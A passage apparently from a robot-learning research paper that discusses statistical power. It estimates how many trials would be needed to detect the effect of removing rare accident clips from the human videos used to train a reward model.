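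Because accidents are rare, the direct test also needs many trials. Robots fail often, so a change in how a reward model treats failure affects many of their attempts. If accidents make up only 2% of human clips, removing them might change a policy's success rate by a few points at most. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 trials for each policy, and the real-robot studies here ran only 20. A simulated robot could run that many. A collection with more accidents, such as videos of people learning a difficult skill, would probably produce a larger effect and need fewer trials.
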